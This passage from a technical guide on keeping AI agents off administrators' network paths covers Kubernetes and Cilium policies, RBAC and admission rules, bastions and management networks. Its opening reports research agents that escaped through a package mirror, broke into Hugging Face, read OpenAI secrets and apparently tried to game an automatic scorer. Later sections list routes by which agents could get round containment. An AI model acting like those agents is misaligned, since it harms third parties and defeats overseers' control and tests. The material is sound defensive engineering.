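| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was |
| 27 June | An alert showed a program probing the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and Artifactory | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
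| 5 July | Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI fixed the known flaws, but agents could still get out through the rebuilt service |

In July, OpenAI removed a credential and closed particular flaws in Artifactory. These repairs were necessary, but agents found other flaws in it within days. Cutting Artifactory off from the internet would have protected against flaws that nobody had found yet. OpenAI contained the incident on 20 July, almost eight weeks after agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

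#### What the agents reached at Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They also became root on at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

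The agents also found credentials for Hugging Face's VPN among the secrets stored in a cluster. They used the credentials to connect an outside machine, a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, to Hugging Face's private network. From there they could get past network rules that protected Hugging Face's code repositories. Because the VPN credentials were stored where production software could read them, that software and anyone who controlled it could reach the internal network.

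Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI models to sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not name OpenAI because Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later reconstruction that covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

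On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in Artifactory led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created entry points in OpenAI's cloud network that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

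#### How far the case applies elsewhere

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents already had a way to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were guarding against, so the attack did not raise their scores.

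These conditions were unusual because the test asked agents to break into software, OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses in its products, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An ordinary coding agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way. But the first attempts to misuse Artifactory came from agents that were missing a file, which often happens to coding agents, and many companies give their agents a package service with internet access.

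#### OpenAI's changes to its network

OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym test, blocked all outbound access for research workloads and removed Artifactory from that environment. Its new design then changed several parts of the network:

- Research clusters may contact only a small set of approved destinations, and the limits also cover routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links.
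- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. They may use only a cached internet service, and only for particular tasks.
- High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the virtual machine and an independent set around the cluster.
- Neither workloads nor the services that support them should be able to change their own network limits.
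- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still use, and it monitors approved connections for intrusions and unusual amounts of data.

The rule about routes through other services addresses the main cause of the incident. The second set of controls should help if agents find a flaw in the first. OpenAI has not published test results showing how well the new design works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new security controls to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. The company also said the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone.

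### Counting what an agent can reach through other services

An agent can reach any destination that a service it commands can reach. To find these destinations, a team lists the services the agent can contact, adds everything those services can contact, and repeats this for each new service. The team should count every connection a service is able to make, not just the ones it is supposed to make. OpenAI intended Artifactory to fetch only packages, but a flaw let agents use it to contact other sites.

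In the running example, the agent has three permitted destinations, which it reaches through the proxy. All four services may have wider access than the agent.

| Service | What it may contact for the agent | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | Almost anything, because the host's firewall blocks account 2002 only from the metadata endpoint | Limit account 2002 to the addresses it needs, on the host and at an outside firewall |
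| Model service | Websites, if the provider offers a search tool | Turn the tool off or use cached results |
| Code repository | Anything that its automatic builds can contact | Give the builds their own allowlist, and require approval before they run the agent's code |
| Package mirror | Public registries, and perhaps any site if it has a flaw | Separate the part that downloads packages from the part that the agent uses |

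The entry for the code repository is easy to overlook. Many repositories automatically build and test each proposed change, so they run code the agent wrote on a different machine with different network access. During the July incident, an agent proposed a change in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. This triggered the repository's automatic process, which made a network connection for the agent.

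The package mirror needs the largest change. The company can divide it into a downloader and a store. The downloader has internet access, takes its list of packages from people and accepts no requests from agents. It copies approved packages into the store, which has no internet access and refuses all writes from agents, whether or not they log in. An agent that finds a flaw in the store may be able to damage it or read its contents, but can't use the store to reach the internet. An agent that needs a new package has to wait until somebody approves it.

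## Applying the separation in Kubernetes clusters and cloud networks

In a Kubernetes cluster, which runs containers across many machines, a firewall rule for account 2001 on one host does little to restrict the agent. Kubernetes may start the agent on a different machine each time, and unrelated containers often run under the same user ID. The rules must apply to the agent's containers on whichever machine they run.

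Kubernetes groups containers into pods and runs each pod on one node, which is a machine in the cluster. The containers in a pod share one network namespace and one address, as Red Hat explains, so network rules in a cluster apply to whole pods. Kubernetes also uses "namespace" for a named section of the cluster, such as `billing`, with its own pods and permissions. Below, "namespace" has this second meaning unless "network" comes before it.

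The API server receives requests from both administrators and programs to inspect or change the cluster. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Kubernetes Networking Introduction*, a program called the kubelet manages the pods on each node, and a network plugin assigns their addresses.

Suppose the company in the running example moves its coding agent into a pod in a namespace called `agents`. A gateway in another namespace replaces the egress proxy for traffic to the code repository and the package mirror, and the agent contacts the model service directly.

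### How a NetworkPolicy selects pods

A NetworkPolicy lists the connections permitted for pods in one namespace that have a given label, such as `app: coding-agent`. A pod can connect anywhere until a policy for outbound traffic selects it. After that, it can open only the listed connections, and replies are allowed automatically. If the destination is another pod with inbound rules, those rules must also permit the connection.

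According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod selected by several policies may make any connection that at least one of them allows, and no policy can block a connection that another allows. Suppose one policy limits the coding agent to three destinations, and a colleague later adds a policy that lets every pod in `agents` connect to the internet on port 443 because another tool there needs updates. The coding agent can now reach the internet on that port too, even though its own policy hasn't changed. To find out what the agent can reach, an administrator has to read every policy that selects its pod.

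A newer type of rule, ClusterNetworkPolicy, can deny connections. Administrators can put a deny rule in its Admin tier, which takes precedence over ordinary policies, so a colleague can't undo it by adding an ordinary policy later. In June, Seetharaman (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*, introduced the current version, which is still an alpha release. AWS's *Limit Pod traffic with Kubernetes network policies* describes the version in EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

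The API server only stores a NetworkPolicy, and the network plugin has to enforce it. If the plugin doesn't support policies, Kubernetes still accepts the policy and lists it, but the policy blocks nothing. The quickest way to check whether a policy is enforced is to try a forbidden connection from a pod it covers.

Some gaps remain even with a suitable plugin:

- A pod can always exchange traffic with its own node. Agents should not run on the nodes that host the API server.
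- Some pods use their node's network directly, which Kubernetes calls host networking. Most plugins can't distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's and ignore policies that select them. Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard, which an administrator can turn on for a namespace, refuses such pods.
- A pod created at about the same time as its policy may start before the plugin has applied the rules. Creating the policy well beforehand avoids this. On EKS, AWS also offers a strict mode in which pods start with no access.
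- Some plugins leave existing connections open when a policy changes, so it is safest to restart the agent's pod after tightening its rules.

### Rules by domain name

Standard policies can specify pods, namespaces and address ranges, but not domain names. This makes it hard to write a rule for a model service whose addresses change without notice. A range wide enough to cover the changes would probably include addresses used by other customers of the same cloud.

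Cilium, a widely used network plugin, adds rules that identify destinations by domain name. According to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, a DNS proxy on each node intercepts the pods' name lookups and records the addresses in the answers. Cilium then permits connections to the addresses recorded for a permitted name while the answer remains valid.

Cilium still enforces the rule by address, so if two sites share an address, permitting one permits the other, much as with a proxy that filters only by name. The method also depends on correct DNS answers. Whoever runs a name server could return any address for a permitted name, so Cilium recommends intercepting only lookups that go to the cluster's own DNS service.

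Managed Kubernetes services differ in their support for egress rules based on domain names. Google's GKE supports them, but the names in a policy can resolve to at most 50 addresses, according to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*. Podala Narasimha reports that Microsoft's AKS offers them as a paid add-on that needs Cilium-based networking. AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced them for EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS manages the nodes, so Narasimha's statement that Amazon's plugin for EKS lacks them is no longer true of every cluster. Clusters outside Auto Mode still need Cilium or an egress proxy.

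### A policy for the agent's pod

This Cilium policy lets the coding agent's pod reach only name resolution, the gateway and the model service:

```
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  namespace: agents
  name: coding-agent-outbound
spec:
  # The pods that this policy selects
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: coding-agent
  egress:
  # Name lookups, for two names only
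  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
    toPorts:
    - rules:
        dns:
        - matchName: "model.example.com"
        - matchName: "gateway.agent-gateway.svc.cluster.local"
      ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
  # The gateway
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        app: gateway
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": agent-gateway
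    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "8080"
        protocol: TCP
  # The model service
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: "model.example.com"
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

Published examples, including Cilium's and Podala Narasimha's, often use the pattern `*`, which permits DNS lookups of any name. An agent could then leak data in the names it looks up, so this policy lists only the two names the agent needs.

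A permitted connection to the model service goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up `model.example.com`. Cilium's proxy finds the name under `dns` and passes the lookup to the cluster's DNS service.
2. The answer contains the address 203.0.113.20, which Cilium records for that name.
3. The agent connects to 203.0.113.20 on port 443. The last rule permits the name and the port, so Cilium lets the packets through.

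Suppose a malicious installation script in the same pod tries to contact `files.example.net`. The proxy refuses the lookup at once because the name isn't listed. If the script skips the lookup by using a numeric address, Cilium drops the packets because no rule permits that address. As with `drop` in nftables, the script gets no reply and waits until it gives up. In Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a test connection to a forbidden site times out this way after five seconds.

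Pods often add the cluster's own suffixes to a short name and try those variants first. The proxy refuses them, and some container images then stop before trying the real name. Setting the pod's `ndots` option to 1 makes the pod try the full name first.

### Shells inside pods

Administrators often need to look inside a running pod, which they can do by opening a shell with `kubectl exec`. Commands in that shell run in the pod's network namespace, so they have the pod's network access regardless of who types them. An administrator inside the coding agent's pod can reach the gateway and the model service but none of the 400 machines. This is usually convenient because the administrator is testing the agent's own connections. The example pod in Kubernetes' *Get a Shell to a Running Container* uses host networking, so a shell there would have the node's network access.

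The same feature is dangerous when an agent can use it. Suppose the coding agent may open shells in the `billing` namespace, where a pod can reach the customer database. The agent's own network policy doesn't allow it to reach the database, but commands it runs in the billing pod come from that pod's address, so the pod's policy applies instead. The agent can also read any credentials in that container. Network policies can't prevent this, because the shell session runs through the API server and the kubelet rather than over the pod network.

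Permission to open a shell therefore has to come from roles, which are lists of permitted actions that the API server checks. Administrators get a role in `agents` that includes `get` on `pods` and both `get` and `create` on `pods/exec`. The agent's service account, the account Kubernetes gives to a program, gets no role that includes `pods/exec` in any namespace. This command asks whether it has the permission in `billing`, and the answer should be `no`:

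```
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=exec \
  --namespace billing \
  --as system:serviceaccount:agents:coding-agent
```

Since version 1.35, Kubernetes has by default required the `create` permission to open any new shell. In earlier versions, some clients needed only `get`, which an administrator might grant believing it only allowed reading.

Roles can grant permissions but not forbid them, so somebody could later give the agent a broad role that happens to include shells. An admission rule, which the API server applies after checking roles, can close this gap:

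```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-agent-shells
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CONNECT"]
      resources: ["pods/exec", "pods/attach", "pods/portforward"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
    expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
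  validations:
  - expression: "false"
    message: "agents may not open shells or forward ports"
```

The condition limits the rule to service accounts in `agents`, so administrators can still open shells wherever their roles allow. The other two resources cover attaching to a running program and forwarding a port, which can also let an agent use another pod. The rule takes effect once an administrator creates a binding for it with the action `Deny`.

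### Separate roles at the API server

Agents and administrators may both use the API server, through which either can change what the other can reach. For example, an agent that can edit network policies could remove its own limits. The agent's role should cover only the namespaces it works in and, where possible, grant only read access.

Some permissions give an agent much more than their names suggest. The table draws mainly on Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

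| Permission | What an agent could gain |
|---|---|
| Create pods | The secrets and service accounts of every program in the namespace |
| List secrets | The contents of the secrets, not just their names |
| Create tokens for service accounts | The identity of another program |
| Edit a namespace's labels | Looser security rules, or network access meant for other namespaces |
| Use `nodes/proxy` | Commands in every pod on a node |

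An agent that can create pods can also get around network policies. If it creates a pod without the label `app: coding-agent`, the policy above doesn't select that pod, so the pod can connect anywhere. A second policy that selects every pod in the namespace and allows no traffic would prevent this, as long as the agent can't give its pod the label of one with wider access.

The `nodes/proxy` permission lets its holder bypass both admission rules and the audit log. Even its `get` form, which looks read-only, lets the holder run commands. Monitoring programs have often been given this permission just to collect statistics. Kubernetes (2026) recommends replacing it with narrower permissions such as `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats`. An agent that reads monitoring data could use these too. Upgrading a cluster does not remove `nodes/proxy` from programs that already have it.

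Kubernetes roles can't restrict requests by their contents. A role that lets an agent change how many copies of a program are running also lets it set the number to zero. To prevent this, Podala Narasimha gives an admission rule that applies only to agents' service accounts. It covers Deployments and StatefulSets, two common types of object for running programs. Agents may not scale these to zero, delete them, or change any in the control-plane namespaces or the `agents` namespace. If an agent and an administrator both ask for zero copies of the billing software, the API server rejects the agent's request but accepts the administrator's, even if their roles are identical. The rule doesn't cover other objects, such as network policies, so the agent's role still has to exclude those.

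Such a rule applies to an agent only by its account name, so it doesn't apply if the agent uses an administrator's cluster login. A login from the built-in group `system:masters` is the worst one to leave accessible to an agent because it bypasses all role checks. Kubernetes' *Authorization* warns against adding anyone to the group.

An agent that never needs the cluster's API server, such as the coding agent, should have no access to it. The Cilium policy already blocks the coding agent from reaching the server, and setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` stops Kubernetes from placing a login token in its pod.

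### Acting on the cluster through a gateway

Some agents have to change the cluster, for instance to restart failing software. In October 2026, Podala Narasimha published a reference architecture in which such agents still have no route to the API server. They send requests to a gateway, which passes permitted ones to tool servers that hold the cluster credentials. Each tool server has its own service account. Code that the agents write runs in a separate namespace, without credentials or outbound access.

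He describes how such an agent would respond to errors in a program called `checkout`:

1. A planning agent asks a second agent, which has only reading tools, to summarise the logs. The planning agent never reads the raw logs, which might contain hidden instructions.
2. The planning agent asks the gateway to restart `checkout`. The gateway checks who is asking, which tool they want and the exact arguments. Because the restart affects a live system, the gateway holds the request.
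3. An engineer approves that request. The approval expires and can't be reused for a different action.
4. The Kubernetes tool server sends the request to the API server, which checks the tool server's role and the admission rules before anything restarts.

The gateway can refuse a harmful request early, using the full context of the task. The admission rules are a backstop in case an agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. He argues that a malicious log line would have to get past three independent controls to shut down `checkout`.

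Podala Narasimha presents a design argument and reports no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. He proposes experiments, such as switching off each layer in turn to see whether the next one holds. Until someone runs them, nobody knows how much each layer adds, or whether engineers would keep reading approval requests carefully after the first few hundred.

A team that copies his published admission rule should also edit it. The rule matches service accounts in the `agents` namespace, but in his design the tool servers make the changes, from another namespace and under their own accounts. As written, the rule would not check ordinary requests that come through the gateway, although his description of the architecture calls for rules that cover the tool servers too.

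The tool servers also need their own network policies, since an agent may be able to use whatever access they have. The Kubernetes tool server's policy could allow inbound connections only from the gateway and outbound connections only to the API server. Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* describes a named destination, `kube-apiserver`, that the outbound rule can use, so administrators don't have to track the API server's address.

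A smaller team can start with a much simpler setup. In July 2026, an article from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, described a single-node cluster in which an agent could reach outside services only through an NGINX proxy. The proxy recorded every request, and firewall rules dropped all other outbound traffic. The author cautions that limiting where an agent connects doesn't make its decisions correct, and that the proxy is one more component to secure.

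### Cloud firewalls, subnets and machine roles

A cloud provider's firewall rules usually apply to a machine or to its network interface, the virtual equivalent of a network card. Like other firewalls outside the host, they can't distinguish an agent from an administrator on the same machine, because both send packets from the same address and the packets don't identify the account that sent them.

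Pods that share a node cause the same difficulty because their packets often leave the cluster with the node's address. *Controlling Pod Egress Traffic with FQDN Network Policies on GKE Dataplane V2* (Chinnadurai, 2023) notes that Google's network firewall filters traffic from all workloads alike, while pod policies can apply only to selected ones. AWS's EKS Auto Mode lets customers choose firewall rules for a group of nodes and put pods on different subnets from their nodes.

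The simplest remedy is to give the agent its own machine. For the running example, with the egress proxy on a third machine, the arrangement could look like this:

| | Agent's machine | Administrator's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet | `10.0.10.0/24` | `10.0.20.0/24` |
| Permitted outbound connections | The egress proxy | 400 machines; the cloud console; the secrets store |
| Route to the company's VPN | No | Yes |
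| Machine role | None | None; the administrator signs in personally |
| Metadata endpoint | Off | Off |

A subnet is a range of addresses within a cloud network. If the agent and the administrator are on separate subnets, each of the 400 machines can accept SSH only from the administrator's range, which protects the machines even if somebody loosens the agent's outbound rules. Each subnet usually has its own routing table too, so the agent's table can leave out the route to the VPN. The subnets still need firewall rules to separate them, because clouds normally route traffic between subnets of the same network.

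A machine role is a set of cloud permissions that belongs to a machine. Any process that can reach the metadata endpoint can normally get the role's credentials, so a role doesn't distinguish between accounts either. A role can also let the agent bypass the network rules. If the agent's role allows it to create machines, the agent could create one in the administrator's subnet with a start-up script. The script would have that subnet's network access, just as a shell opened in another pod has that pod's access.

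Closing the metadata endpoint takes a separate step. Requests to it don't cross the cloud network in the ordinary way, so the provider's firewall rules often don't apply to them. If nothing on the machine needs the endpoint, the administrator can turn it off in the machine's settings. Otherwise, the administrator has to block the agent's access to it with a rule in the host's own firewall.

In a cluster, the company can reserve a group of nodes for agents and put them on their own subnet. If an agent breaks out of its container and becomes root on its node, it can remove Cilium's rules there, but the cloud firewall still blocks its access to the administrator's 400 machines. The firewall has to allow traffic to the API server because every kubelet needs it. The agent could then use the kubelet's credential, though Kubernetes can limit what that credential can access based on which pods are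 on the node.

On these nodes too, a pod that reaches the metadata endpoint may receive the node's credentials. The Cilium policy above doesn't permit access to the endpoint. A pod that needs a cloud service can use a workload identity tied to its own service account. Podala Narasimha advises having the team that runs the cluster control the link between that account and its cloud role. Otherwise, an agent that can edit its own namespace might be able to give itself wider cloud permissions.

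## Keeping the administrators' route separate and available

The firewall rules and subnets described so far keep the agent away from the 400 machines, but the administrator still has to reach them. The administrator path is the set of accounts, devices and network routes that administrators use to do so. Anyone using it can usually change the rules that confine the agent, so a company has to keep agents off it. The path also has to keep working when other systems fail, because administrators need it to repair them.

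### From the keyboard to the machine

Suppose the disk of the billing server, one of the 400 machines, is full. On a well-protected path, the repair goes like this:

1. The administrator opens a laptop reserved for administration.
2. The administrator signs in with a password and touches a physical security key. The sign-in service issues an SSH certificate that is valid for one hour.
3. The laptop connects to a bastion host (also called a jump host), a hardened gateway for administrators' connections. The bastion checks the certificate and confirms that somebody has opened a support ticket for the billing server.
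4. The bastion passes the connection on over a management network, which carries only administrative traffic. The billing server accepts SSH only from the bastion.
5. The administrator clears the disk. The billing server sends a record of the commands to a separate log server, and the bastion closes the connection when the hour is up.

The bastion needs its own timer because SSH checks a certificate only at login, so an open session could otherwise outlast it.

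| Stage | What it stops an agent from doing | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated laptop | Reading the administrator's keys or using an open session | An agent installed on that laptop |
| Physical security key | Logging in with a copied password or key file | A session that is already open |
| Bastion | Connecting to the machines directly | A valid login from a compromised laptop |
| Management network | Reaching the machines' management addresses | A machine or service connected to both networks |
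| Time limit and record | Using an old login later, or acting without a trace | Harm done within the hour |

### The administrator's device

Whoever controls the administrator's device can act as the administrator at every later stage. *Security architecture anti-patterns*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that is less trusted than the system. The NCSC counts any device that browses the web or reads external email as untrusted. An AI agent reads web pages and other people's text as part of its work, so a laptop that runs one should count as untrusted too.

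NCSC explains that a bastion, which some companies rely on to solve this, can't make an untrusted device trustworthy. A bastion helps the company monitor administrators and can reduce the number of services exposed to the outside. But malware on an administrator's laptop can take over a session after sign-in, even with two-factor authentication, and the bastion will let it through. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* likewise warns that the security of the original device limits every later safeguard, including jump servers.

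Microsoft calls a device dedicated to administrative work a privileged access workstation. Its *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* points out that if administrators use an ordinary computer instead, a keystroke logger on it could capture their passwords.

Carrying two laptops is inconvenient, so NCSC also accepts "browse-down", in which the administrator does riskier work in a virtual machine on the trusted device, or on a remote machine opened from it. A coding agent belongs in that less trusted environment, along with the browser and email. Running the agent on the laptop itself and the administrative tools in a virtual machine doesn't protect those tools, because software on the laptop can often record what the administrator types into the virtual machine and may be able to read its files.

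Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* sorts accounts by how much they control and bars those in the top tier from logging in to less secure machines, where their credentials could leak. The current version, *Design an enterprise access architecture*, puts identity systems, central access rules and network controls in the top tier. The login for the company's outside firewall is therefore in the top tier, which is another reason to keep it off the shared host.

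### A separate management network

Out-of-band management means reaching machines by a different path from the one that carries ordinary traffic. NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes two ways to build it. The more secure one is a physically separate network, with its own cables and switches and a dedicated port on each device. Administrators' workstations connect to that network and nothing else. Some companies use a less expensive virtual network, which shares the ordinary cables and separates the traffic by configuration. A mistake can then send management traffic over the ordinary network. NSA recommends encrypting management traffic in both designs.

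NSA warns of an often overlooked flaw in virtual networks that share a sign-in or logging server with the ordinary network. An attacker who takes over that server can cross from one network to the other. If the agent's machine and the 400 machines' management ports all sent their logs to one server, a flaw in that server could let the agent cross too.

In December 2024, after attackers linked to China broke into major telecommunications companies, CISA, other US agencies and their partners published *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. The guidance recommends a physically separate management network for network equipment, and a sign-in server with no link to the main corporate identity store. It also recommends preventing devices from opening management connections to each other, so that an attacker can't use one compromised device to reach the rest.

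Many servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to restart or repair the server remotely. CISA (2023) notes that these controllers run independently of the operating system, even when the server is shut down. The host's nftables rules therefore don't protect them, and their addresses belong on the management network. A user or process with root access to a server can often change the settings of that server's controller through an internal connection, which is another reason to block connections between controllers.

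A management network can let an attacker bypass the defences between a system's layers. NCSC describes systems with several layers of defence for ordinary traffic but a single switch connecting every layer's management ports. It recommends a separate bastion and different credentials for each layer. If the company in the running example split its 400 machines into four equal groups this way, an attacker who took over one bastion could reach 100 machines through it instead of all 400.

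### Access based on identity and device

*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that Google was removing its need for a privileged internal network because attackers who get past a company's outer firewall can access such a network fairly easily.

*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), a later article in the same series, describes how the system works. Each device has a certificate, and an inventory service records its owner, software and updates. The system uses this record to assign the device a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. Employees connect through gateways such as web proxies and SSH servers. A central service permits or refuses each request after checking the person, the device and the access policy. A laptop that lacks minor updates might lose access to some business applications but keep access to others.

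Both approaches would stop an agent on a server even if the agent had obtained an administrator's password, because it would have no route to the management network or, under BeyondCorp, no approved device.

Once an agent gets inside a management network, the network offers little further protection if its machines trust whatever connects from it. A VPN login can be enough to get in, as when agents used Hugging Face's VPN credentials. BeyondCorp, by contrast, gives no extra access for being on the internal network. Neither approach stops an agent that runs in the administrator's session on an approved laptop, because the person, device and network all appear correct.

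BeyondCorp depends on more software and data than a management network, which is simpler but requires buying and maintaining extra equipment. Google's inventory drew on more than 15 data sources, and Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices can lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of their applications. They believe that BeyondCorp substantially improved Google's security, but they give no figures on attacks, and neither do NSA and CISA for management networks.

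Identity and device checks can be combined with a small management network. The checks suit everyday access to applications and servers, while the management network suits the equipment they depend on, such as switches, firewalls and the sign-in service. But buying an identity-based product does not remove old routes. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber guidance targets legacy trust in network access*, NCSC has warned that poorly designed deployments can leave broad access paths in place.

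A company that changes its administrator path should first find out what the change will break. Before enforcing its new rules, Google logged which connections would fail under them, and gave each exception an owner and an expiry date. The logs also showed services that people thought they had shut down.

### Rules that keep agents off the path

*No route from agents to management addresses.* These include the bastion, the machines' management ports, the baseboard controllers and the settings pages of firewalls. Suppose the bastion is on the administrator's subnet, `10.0.20.0/24`, and the management network uses `10.0.30.0/23`. The firewall on the shared host already limits account 2001 to the proxy, but the proxy's own account can connect almost anywhere. One more rule closes that gap:

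```
meta skuid 2002 ip daddr { 10.0.20.0/24, 10.0.30.0/23 } counter reject
```

A firewall outside the host should refuse the same connections in case an agent becomes root.

*No forwarded SSH keys on shared hosts.* The administrator should log in to the shared host only to repair it, and never continue from there to other machines. These lines in the laptop's SSH settings provide a direct route to each machine through the bastion:

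```
Host *.internal.example.com
    ProxyJump bastion.example.com
    ForwardAgent no
    ControlMaster no
```

With `ProxyJump`, the laptop itself logs in to the final machine, so the private key stays on the laptop and the bastion only passes on encrypted data. `ForwardAgent no` keeps the key agent's socket off the other machines. `ControlMaster no` prevents later logins from skipping the security key by reusing an open connection. SSH uses the first value it finds for each setting, so these lines should come before any general ones.

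With `ProxyJump`, the bastion can't record commands, so the destination machines have to. A bastion that decrypts sessions can record them, but whoever controls it can also read and alter every session.

Once the administrator stops connecting onward from the shared host, the host no longer needs the VPN or a route to the 400 machines. The outside firewall can then drop the administrator's 402 destinations from that host's list.

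*Sign-in that needs a person's physical device.* DWP's *Privileged User Access* (2026), a security standard from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, requires a phishing-resistant second factor on a separate device for privileged work. SSH supports keys that work only with a physical security key:

```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -O verify-required
```

Each login then needs a touch and a PIN or fingerprint, which an agent can't supply. The 400 machines also have to stop accepting the administrator's old key files, or an agent that finds one can still log in with it.

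Agents should not run on the administrator's workstation. Touching a security key shows that a person is present, but not which login the person meant to approve. An agent running in the same session could start a login just as the administrator expects to touch the key for another one, and the touch could approve the agent's login instead.

An agent that can't use the administrators' route might still ask a person to use it. A message such as "please open port 22 to finish the update" could come from a well-meaning agent or from somebody who has manipulated it. DWP requires privileged changes requested by message, phone or video to be confirmed through a second, cryptographically verifiable channel. It introduced the rule partly because AI can imitate voices and faces, but the rule works equally well for requests from agents.

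### When the agent's job is administration

An agent that installs updates on all 400 machines needs access to every one of them. Official guidance includes little about this case. DWP requires that any use of agentic AI tools be approved and traceable to a named user and a unique agent ID, with full logging and monitoring. These rules establish who is responsible for the agent, but not how much access it should have. A company can choose among three arrangements.

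#### The agent proposes and a person applies

The agent writes the change, and an administrator reviews it and applies it from the dedicated workstation, so the agent needs no access to the machines being changed. This arrangement suits changes that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as new firewall rules.

Administrators must take the time to review an agent's script properly before running it. An administrator who runs it unread gives unreviewed code an administrator's full permissions. For the most sensitive operating system privileges, DWP requires at least two people to take part. For example, a "gatekeeper" can enable the operation and an "executor" can carry it out. An agent may prepare such a change, but it does not count as one of the two people.

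#### A gateway with narrow commands

A small service holds the credentials and offers the agent a few fixed actions, such as reading a machine's status, installing approved updates and restarting a named program. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Management access* recommends similar limits for administration in general. It advises choosing programming interfaces over SSH, because they are easier to restrict, and choosing actions defined and audited in advance over manual work.

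A gateway can also limit the agent's speed. If it let the agent update one machine every six minutes, all 400 would take 40 hours, which is acceptable for most updates. DWP's limit for near-real-time monitoring of critical privileges is 15 minutes. If somebody noticed a bad update within that time, the agent would have damaged about three machines instead of 400.

This arrangement suits frequent, predictable work, but somebody has to write and review each new action. People will be tempted to add a general one such as "run this command", which would turn the gateway into an ordinary shell with the gateway's credentials.

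#### A separate path for agents

Sometimes nobody can predict which commands an agent will need, for instance when it is diagnosing a fault. In that case, the agent can have its own bastion, credentials and address range, separate from the administrator's.

NCSC's advice on outside suppliers is a good model for agents, since both need access to only part of a system. A supplier should be able to reach only the systems it supports, through an access system that it does not share with other suppliers. NCSC suggests enabling the connection only while somebody is working on a support ticket, and recording which user ran each command. For an agent, this could mean SSH access to one machine for one hour.

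During that hour, an agent with root access can do anything on the machine. The machine should therefore hold no keys that work elsewhere, and the company should be able to rebuild it quickly.

#### Choosing among them

DWP divides privileged access into four tiers. Tier 0 contains the accounts on which all other administration depends, such as the root account of a cloud service. Tier 1 covers critical systems that many others rely on. Tier 2 includes root access to a single front-end web server, and tier 3 includes triggering a predefined action.

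A cautious company could give agents a narrow gateway for tier 3, open a separate path for particular tier 2 jobs, and let them only propose changes for tiers 0 and 1. DWP sets no such rule for agents, but it requires privileged access workstations by default for tiers 0 and 1, and agents should not run on those. A fixed action that can change all 400 machines at once is much more powerful than tier 3 suggests, so it needs a speed limit or a person's approval.

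### When the network itself fails

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline for about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Facebook (2021) explained the next day that, during routine maintenance, somebody had run a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

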